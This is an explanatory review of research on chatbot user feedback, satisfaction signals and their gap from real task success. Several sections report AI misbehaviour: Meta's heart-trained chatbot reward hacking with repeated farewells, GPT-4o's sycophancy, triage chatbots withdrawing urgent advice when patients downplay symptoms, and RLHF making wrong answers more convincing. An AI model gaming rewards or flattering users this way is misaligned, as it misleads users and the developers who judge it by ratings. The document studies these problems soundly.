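How much feedback an analyst finds depends on what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations from Arena and *WildChat*. They found feedback in 43 of 74 second messages on Arena, where people were testing chatbots, and in 30 of 34 in *WildChat*, where people were mostly doing everyday tasks. From the fifth message on, almost every message contained feedback. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

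These shares are far above Google's 8% because Liu and colleagues counted more kinds of message. Besides praise, they included rephrased requests, remarks that an answer was wrong, corrections and requests for missing information. If a user asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a chart, Liu and colleagues count the request as a sign that the first chart fell short. A sentiment classifier would probably rate the same message as neutral.

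Other researchers treat some follow-up questions as a good sign. *BoRP* (2026) describes a scale of user acceptance on which strong praise scores 5, an in-depth follow-up question scores 4 and insults score 1. Suppose the tax user asks whether she can also deduct the cost of a new bed for the spare room. We couldn't tell from her message alone whether she was pleased with the answer and wanted to know more, or thought the chatbot should have mentioned deductions already.

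People can still apply a single set of definitions fairly consistently. When two of the researchers labelled the same messages as positive, negative or neither, they agreed with a kappa of 0.74. Automatic detection was much less reliable. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages the researchers labelled as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

### Feedback as a training signal

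Companies can also use feedback to train chatbots, but relying on praise is risky. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random prompts. Some users had praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused, so rewarding praised answers could teach chatbots to comply with such requests.

The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, write new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version they gave it only the prompt, and in another they added the original answer and the complaint. For comparison, they also had it answer randomly chosen prompts. They then trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

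They tested the models on MT-Bench and on WildBench, a set of longer and more complex requests from real users, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the scores after training on conversations from *WildChat*. Higher scores are better, but the two tests use different scales.

| Training material | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
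| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint produced the best results on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench. With Arena conversations, showing the complaint again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and on MT-Bench it helped only Vicuna. Much of Mistral's improvement did not depend on complaints, since training on answers to random prompts produced most of the gain on MT-Bench and a larger gain on WildBench.

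Liu and colleagues suggest that requests in WildBench state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. For example, someone may ask for a curry recipe and then complain that it contains meat. A new recipe without meat suits that person, but training on it could teach the model to leave out meat when nobody asked. Also, another model judges the answers in these tests, so the results don't show whether users would be more satisfied.

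### Learning what satisfaction looks like

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR, an earlier method that uses users' ratings to help decide which messages count as good or bad signs. GPT-4 reads conversations that users have rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses these lists in batches into a rubric, a short set of common patterns, and uses the rubric to score unrated conversations.

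The rubric lets an analyst see why a conversation received a low score. It can also detect dissatisfaction that doesn't sound negative, such as a user calmly rephrasing the same question several times. In tests with few rated conversations, SPUR was more accurate than existing methods. Microsoft proposed using it to find feedback in messages to the web version of Copilot.

SPUR labels users only as satisfied or dissatisfied, although many messages express neither. To compare SPUR with a newer method, *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) treated scores near the middle as neutral. SPUR's rubric also depends on the small group of users who click the thumbs buttons. If they express themselves differently from other users, the rubric may work poorly for everyone else.

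### Good and bad interactions on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied message analysis on a much larger scale, sampling one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5 labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown, according to whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Its input included up to ten earlier messages and the next two.

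Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by mid-2025. Changes in topic probably explain little of this rise. Technical help, which had only 2.7 good interactions for each bad one, fell from 12% to about 5% of messages, but multimedia requests, such as creating images, had an even lower ratio of 1.7 and grew from 2% to 7%. Better answers could explain the rise, but so could politer users or disappointed users leaving.

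The developers at Google wrote about seven negative messages for every positive one, almost the reverse of the ChatGPT figures. Even in technical help, ChatGPT had nearly three good interactions for each bad one. The two groups of users may have behaved differently, but the definitions of good and bad may also differ. OpenAI didn't publish the prompt for this classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether it counts a user moving on to the next step as a good sign. Neither ratio can therefore serve as a general satisfaction rate.

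To validate the classifier, Chatterji and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on conversations from *WildChat*. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical commentary on the study, the comparison used 149 conversations, and the human labellers had a kappa of only 0.13 on interaction quality. If chance agreement was 50%, that kappa means the labellers agreed about 57% of the time.

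People agree so little with one another that there is no firm standard for judging the classifier. Averaging over a million messages can cancel out random errors, but it would not remove a consistent tendency to mistake politeness for satisfaction. Users' direct ratings do support one of the classifier's findings, that satisfaction was higher when people asked ChatGPT for information or advice than when they asked it to carry out a task.

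### Predicting one person's satisfaction

A user's past ratings may still help predict what she thought of an answer when she writes nothing after it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested this with 90 people, many of them students. They had used a chatbot in Chinese to plan meals, gifts, trips and ways of learning a skill, and rated 6,474 answers from 1 to 5.

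A language model predicts how a user will rate travel advice by first reading her rated conversations about the other tasks. It summarises her preferences, including what raises an answer from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. It then scores each travel answer without seeing her reaction. A final step adjusts the scores to match the spread of her past ratings, so that predictions are higher for a user who tends to rate generously.

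| Method | Correlation with the user's ratings | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric learned in the style of SPUR | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Language model with a general rubric | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The user's ratings of similar earlier answers | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Summary of the user's preferences | 0.36 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the share of dissatisfied turns that a method finds with the share of turns it flags as dissatisfied that really are, and a perfect method would score 1. Reusing a person's earlier ratings gave almost as high a correlation as the full method. Much of the full method's advantage may therefore come from knowing how generously each person rates. The full method was clearly better at finding dissatisfied turns, but it accounted for only about 13% of the variation in ratings.

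Wang and colleagues then used these predictions to compare seven models on 300 turns from the same conversations. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked above a middle group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. No user rated the new answers, so the ranking is of predicted satisfaction. The researchers recommend using the benchmark to screen models before testing them with people.

### Mouse and eye movements

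People also react to answers in ways they don't write down. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 comparisons, models given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding mouse and eye movements raised their accuracy to 64%.

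Workers tended to spend more time on answers they liked and to get further through them. Mouse movements were more useful than eye movements overall, partly because people had to scroll through long answers. The 64% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the most useful measurements using the same data they tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

### The privacy cost

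This kind of tracking can happen without users noticing, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to do it without consent. Conversation logs can reveal even more, since people ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships.

Two researchers in the Google study read some of the developers' messages, but OpenAI's researchers didn't read any of the ChatGPT messages they studied. Instead, a program removed personal details, and language models then labelled what remained. The sample left out deleted conversations and messages from users who said they were under 18 or who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages.

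These protections make the results harder to check. Because the researchers couldn't read the ChatGPT conversations, they tested their classifiers on *WildChat*, whose users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. People who accept that exchange may ask for different things or complain in different ways than other users do. Google can't release its logs, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis of them.

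Another risk, Liu and colleagues warn, is that a model trained on conversations may reproduce private details from them. If the tax user mentioned her income while correcting the chatbot, the message that showed her dissatisfaction could also expose her finances.

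## Feedback buttons and live product experiments

A click on a feedback button reveals far less about a person than her messages do, but the tax user's thumbs-up also doesn't show whether she liked the answer's accuracy, speed or tone. Companies still use these clicks to compare versions of a chatbot and to train new ones.

### Who clicks

Most answers receive no rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, developers gave ratings in only about 2% of conversations. Users who click may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 5% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The company receives nine thumbs-up and five thumbs-down, a 64% approval rate, although 90% of its users are satisfied. If satisfied users later become twice as likely to click, the rate rises to 78% even though satisfaction hasn't changed.

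An A/B test randomly assigns live users to different versions of a product, which removes much of this problem. Each group should contain about the same mix of people who click and people who don't, so a difference in click rates comes from either the versions or chance. But a version can also make people more willing to click without making them more satisfied, for instance by ending its answers in a way that invites a reaction.

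### Hearts on Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried to train its chatbot, Meta AI, on the hearts that users can attach to an answer by holding a finger on it. About 0.1% of answers receive a heart, most often when people want companionship, recommendations or help with personal writing. People often leave one as they finish a conversation.

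To find a reaction associated with longer-term satisfaction, Meta's researchers checked whether new users' first-day feedback was related to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for how many prompts each person sent and how often they generated images. Users whose share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

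The researchers call the first two relationships strong, but they are modest in practice. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds raise that to 31.6%. Ten percentage points is also a large increase when the average answer has a 0.1% chance of a heart, although someone who sends ten prompts on the first day can reach it with a single heart. People who already enjoy talking to chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so the figures don't show that answers that earn hearts cause people to come back.

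### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues next trained a reward model, which predicts how people will rate an answer, on a million answers, 10% of which had hearts. Every answer without a heart served as a negative example, including those that users liked but didn't give a heart. The model therefore learned to distinguish answers with hearts from ordinary answers, rather than good answers from bad ones.

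The model scored an answer that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time. It gave higher scores to warm, empathetic language and farewells, but was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals.

To see whether the model could forecast the results of live tests, the researchers used ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. They compared each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.99, but even 0.80 would let Meta reject many unpromising versions before releasing them.

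This correlation is with hearts, not satisfaction. If a version's heart rate had a correlation of only 0.3 with how satisfied its users were, the reward model's scores could have any correlation with satisfaction from about 0 to 0.58, even though they predicted hearts almost perfectly. Han and colleagues don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself, and they warn that the score would give too much weight to a positive tone if Meta used it alone. They still call hearts a solid proxy for satisfaction, mainly because of their modest association with retention. They also found that retention can be much harder to predict than hearts.

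### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, a reward model selected the best, and the training made similar answers more likely. The heart model scored the answers to some prompts, and models trained on experts' judgements of helpfulness and safety scored the rest. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

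| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can leave several hearts. The aggressive version's gain is probably too large for this problem to explain.

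Helpfulness fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret. Helpfulness was scored with a Bradley-Terry model, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Arena scores. The differences between scores are more informative. On the formula's natural scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that the experts would prefer its typical answer to one from the baseline about 44% of the time, a deficit of roughly 43 points on Arena's scale. For the moderate version, the figure is 48%.

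Both versions trained on hearts gave slightly more unsafe answers than the baseline. They also became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The aggressive version also overused closings like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a higher score without doing the job better. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation.

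However, the farewells probably contributed little to the 28% gain. If saying "bye" doubles an answer's chance of a heart, adding it to another 2% of answers would raise total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone. That makes the problem harder to fix, because a chatbot that has become slightly more pleasant and slightly less useful is harder to spot than one that keeps saying goodbye. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

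### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI released the new version on 24 and 25 April. Users complained publicly, and The Decoder (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also called ChatGPT annoying. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

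OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, more specific explanation says the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

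Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. In such tests, the company looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. It released the update because of the users' apparent approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

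Part of the difficulty was that the training and the A/B test had the same weakness. If users tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, training on thumbs ratings produces more flattery, and a test that counts thumbs ratings then shows an improvement. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, it published no figures from the A/B test, and the update changed several things at once. Meta's experiment is better evidence of the effect of user feedback, since its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

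Users' choices between two answers may have added to the problem caused by ratings of single answers. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article quoted in a reader's published notes, reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on these choices, which ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on such signals did well with users but hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, pairwise votes from real users can have the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings.

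### What OpenAI changed

After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.

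OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates, and it now publishes dated notes on small changes, such as one to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. Outside researchers can use these notes to check whether a change in users' ratings or behaviour coincided with an update.

A few months after the withdrawal, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about clicks and time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It also said it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Returns are much easier to count than completed tasks, but people can return without having been helped, as the tax user did after getting a wrong answer.

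When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, but Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some were devoted to it and protested, partly because they found its successor cold. An average rating across all users would barely reflect such a small group, however strongly its members felt.

### Whether people prefer answers that agree with them

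In the PRISM-X experiment, participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers, but that was only a correlation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect directly by randomly assigning 2,405 Americans to answers that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants then read a single reply. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower participants who received agreement scored, on scales from 1 to 7, than those who did not.

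| Outcome | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also put more trust in answers that agreed with them, and often described those answers as objective or fair. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

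The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and mechanical. Tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality or on how people judged their own behaviour, so a friendly tone didn't explain these results. Users did give Meta's chatbot more hearts after it became more cheerful, but people may value tone more in casual chat than when they want a verdict on an argument.

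In the second experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the advice and the other half that an AI had. Those told it was a person gave the writer higher ratings, but the advice influenced both groups equally.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in ratings came from enjoying agreement and how much from disliking criticism, although training on ratings would push a company towards agreement in either case. Participants also had only one interaction and reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who became more confident may have been right. For that reason, the imagined disputes are stronger evidence that agreement can mislead people.

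The agreeing chatbot in the third experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the same forum. Readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar conflict between ratings and users' interests in ordinary conversations with Claude. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for conversations in which users risked coming to believe something false, letting Claude make moral judgements for them, or handing over important personal decisions. Some users, for example, sent a partner messages exactly as Claude had written them. The researchers mostly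 measured the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards.

AI models graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a validation test, more than 95% of their grades were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe risk, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

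To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations graded moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it didn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

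Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the problem. It was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or made moral judgements that weren't their own. But the researchers often identified those cases from expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost inevitable and don't show that thumbs ratings reliably catch this kind of harm. Someone who regrets a message a week later may never return to the conversation to change the rating.

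These ratings can't show that the risky behaviour itself pleased people. Users who wanted reassurance may have rated more generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Cheng and colleagues' random assignment makes it more plausible that agreement caused some of the approval, at least in personal disputes.

The risks also became more common in the rated conversations during the year, but this may partly reflect a change in who gave feedback. Sharma and colleagues point out that as chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to complain about such mistakes. Other conversations then make up a larger share of the feedback, even if they are no more common in everyday use.

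Finally, the researchers tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude would encourage the same behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select among them. This didn't change the share of risky answers much. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why it didn't show the clear preference for the behaviour that users' thumbs ratings suggest. But it didn't discourage the behaviour either, so a developer who wanted less of it would need to target it separately.

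### What feedback buttons do well

The people who click these buttons are using the product for their own needs, unlike some Arena visitors and paid participants. Someone who clicks thumbs-down in ChatGPT has usually asked for something they wanted and is judging the whole product, including its memory of earlier conversations. Han and colleagues make a similar argument against relying only on expert annotators, whose priorities may differ from those of everyday users.

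Individual ratings can also train a reward model almost as well as pairwise votes. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to whether a person had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred than one trained on the full pairs. The labels came from direct comparisons, so real thumbs ratings, which people give for many reasons, might work less well.

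Speed is another advantage. Suppose users normally click thumbs-down on 0.5% of answers and a faulty release raises this to 0.6%. A company would need about 86,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a large service can collect that many quickly. OpenAI monitored user feedback and other signals after the GPT-4o release, and within two days it knew something was wrong. This kind of monitoring works best for faults that people notice and dislike, such as an answer that stops halfway. Flattery is harder to catch because many people enjoy it at first.

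Companies can also use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations to examine, then judge the answers by a different standard. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. The test cases came from user complaints, but the score depended on accuracy, so a model couldn't improve its score just by being more charming.

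This kind of test can overstate the newer model's improvement, though. If the flagged errors came from the older model, the test contains questions that model is known to have failed, and almost any replacement would do better on them. The test also includes only the mistakes that users recognised. The tax user gave a thumbs-up to the wrong answer she received, so the test would have missed her conversation.

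## Trials that compare satisfaction with task success

To find out how often users are satisfied with wrong answers, researchers have to measure task success independently of users' opinions, then compare the two.

### Three kinds of task success

Users can report success themselves, as when Arena's users confirm that an agent has completed a task. But someone who overlooks an error, as the tax user did, will be satisfied and report success because they believe the task was done correctly. Researchers who compare only those two answers can find close agreement even when many tasks have failed.

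An expert or an AI model can judge the conversation instead. An accountant reading the transcript would have noticed the wrong box, but would not have known about any financial details the user left out.

Researchers can also check success using evidence from outside the conversation. The tax office's records show whether a tax form was right, hidden tests show whether a program works, and a shop's database shows whether a refund went through. These checks don't depend on anyone's impression of the chatbot, but they cover only what their designers thought to look for. For example, a program can pass every test and still be too tangled to maintain.

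### How much time programmers think they save

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' impressions with recorded working times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

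Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

These programmers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Judging the effect of AI is harder because it requires them to estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they never observed.

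Becker and colleagues asked programmers about speed, not satisfaction. Some programmers said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. They could reasonably have been satisfied with a tool that made the work easier, even though they misjudged how long it took. The programmers also recorded their own working times, which were only partly checked against screen recordings.

The result applies to experts using early 2025 tools on large projects they knew well. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

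METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The missing tasks are probably those on which AI saves the most time, so the true benefit is likely larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. The original trial had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

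In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers can be right. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a day, but she would never have spent a day on it.

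METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The check was small and informal, but it is another reason not to treat users' estimates of their own productivity as measurements.

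### Whether programmers prefer the more useful assistant

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the assistants that programmers like best also help them most. In the study, 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Hidden tests checked each solution. Some participants had no AI, some had an assistant that completed code as they typed, and others could ask a chatbot for help.

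The models are far out of date, but the comparison between them is still informative. Participants without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Code completions accepted | Helpfulness rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

GPT-3.5 came first on all three measures. The larger of the two CodeLlama models saved more time than the smaller one, but participants accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it as less helpful. Some complained that its completions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as those of the other two models.

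Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't track productivity. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models (p = 0.19) and the 64 seconds the larger model saved compared with no AI (p = 0.12) could both easily be due to chance. The number of tasks people completed also didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. The trial does show that preference and usefulness can diverge for ordinary reasons, such as slow replies.

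Participants used GPT-4o only as a chatbot and gave it the highest rating, 6.9, but it saved them 60 seconds per task, slightly less than CodeLlama 34B did. The researchers added the GPT-4o group later, so its members may have differed from the randomly assigned participants.

The researchers also checked whether accepted code was still in the program up to a minute later, which gave a different picture from acceptance. Code from the larger CodeLlama model was kept more often than code from the smaller one, which fits the time savings. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so a company may learn more from what they keep than from what they accept.

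### Preparing for a doctor's appointment

A wrong medical answer can do more harm than a slow programming task, and patients often have trouble recognizing that an answer is wrong. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

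*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by researchers at Google of chatbots that help patients prepare for an appointment. The trial ran until May 2026. The researchers randomly assigned users of Google's health app to a basic chatbot or to one of two versions that followed a set procedure. Those two versions asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. All three chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 adults.

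Participants rated the experience immediately afterwards. Three doctors separately judged a sample of 272 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. The table combines the two structured versions.

| Outcome | Judged by | Basic chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the tool | Patients | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Felt prepared | Patients | 57.0% | 73.8% |
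| Comprehensive at every step | Doctors | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Suited to the patient's situation | Doctors | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Medically safe at every step | Doctors | 96.4% | 93.7% |

Patients and doctors both preferred the structured chatbot, and every difference except the one in safety was statistically significant. A company would have chosen the same design using either set of ratings.

For individual conversations, however, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the patients' answers and any of the doctors' ratings. They conclude that satisfaction can't replace a measure of clinical quality. That conclusion is sound, but the result doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The researchers tested whether each correlation was greater than 0.3, not whether it was greater than zero. Even with a completed survey for all 272 conversations, an observed correlation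 would have needed to reach about 0.4 to pass that test. The doctors also rated almost every conversation as safe, and ratings that barely vary can't correlate strongly with satisfaction. The study would probably have detected a strong relationship but could easily have missed a modest one.

The doctors judged only conversations that patients had finished, and 42% of patients' conversations ended early. The appointment itself would have been the best check, but only 59 people reported having one within two weeks. Among them, 72% of those who used the structured chatbot and 69% of those who used the basic one said they had raised the topics they had prepared. The group was too small to show whether feeling better prepared led to a better appointment.

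Patients may also want something that good medical advice doesn't include. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India assessed fictional consultations. Some found a chatbot that recommended rest "too passive", and several said a consultation without a prescription had little value. They also saw short, firm instructions as a sign of competence and trusted a chatbot less if it offered options.

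A more dangerous conflict arises when patients want reassurance. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test chatbots that advise people how urgently they need care. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding during pregnancy, but often withdrew their advice to get help when the patient played down the symptom without adding any medical facts. A version for Kenya initially kept its advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after the developers revised it.

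*SIM-UT* argues that user feedback would probably not expose this fault, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly and a worried patient may welcome the reassurance. This is a prediction, since no real patients rated these conversations, but if it is correct, patients could be more satisfied with answers that put them in more danger.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

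If people approve of some wrong answers, training a model to win approval could make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models that are now outdated. One answered questions about long passages and defended its answers, and the other wrote programs.

The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with rewards from a model of people's votes on Arena and the other with rewards from a model of people's judgements on similar questions. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few easy tests.

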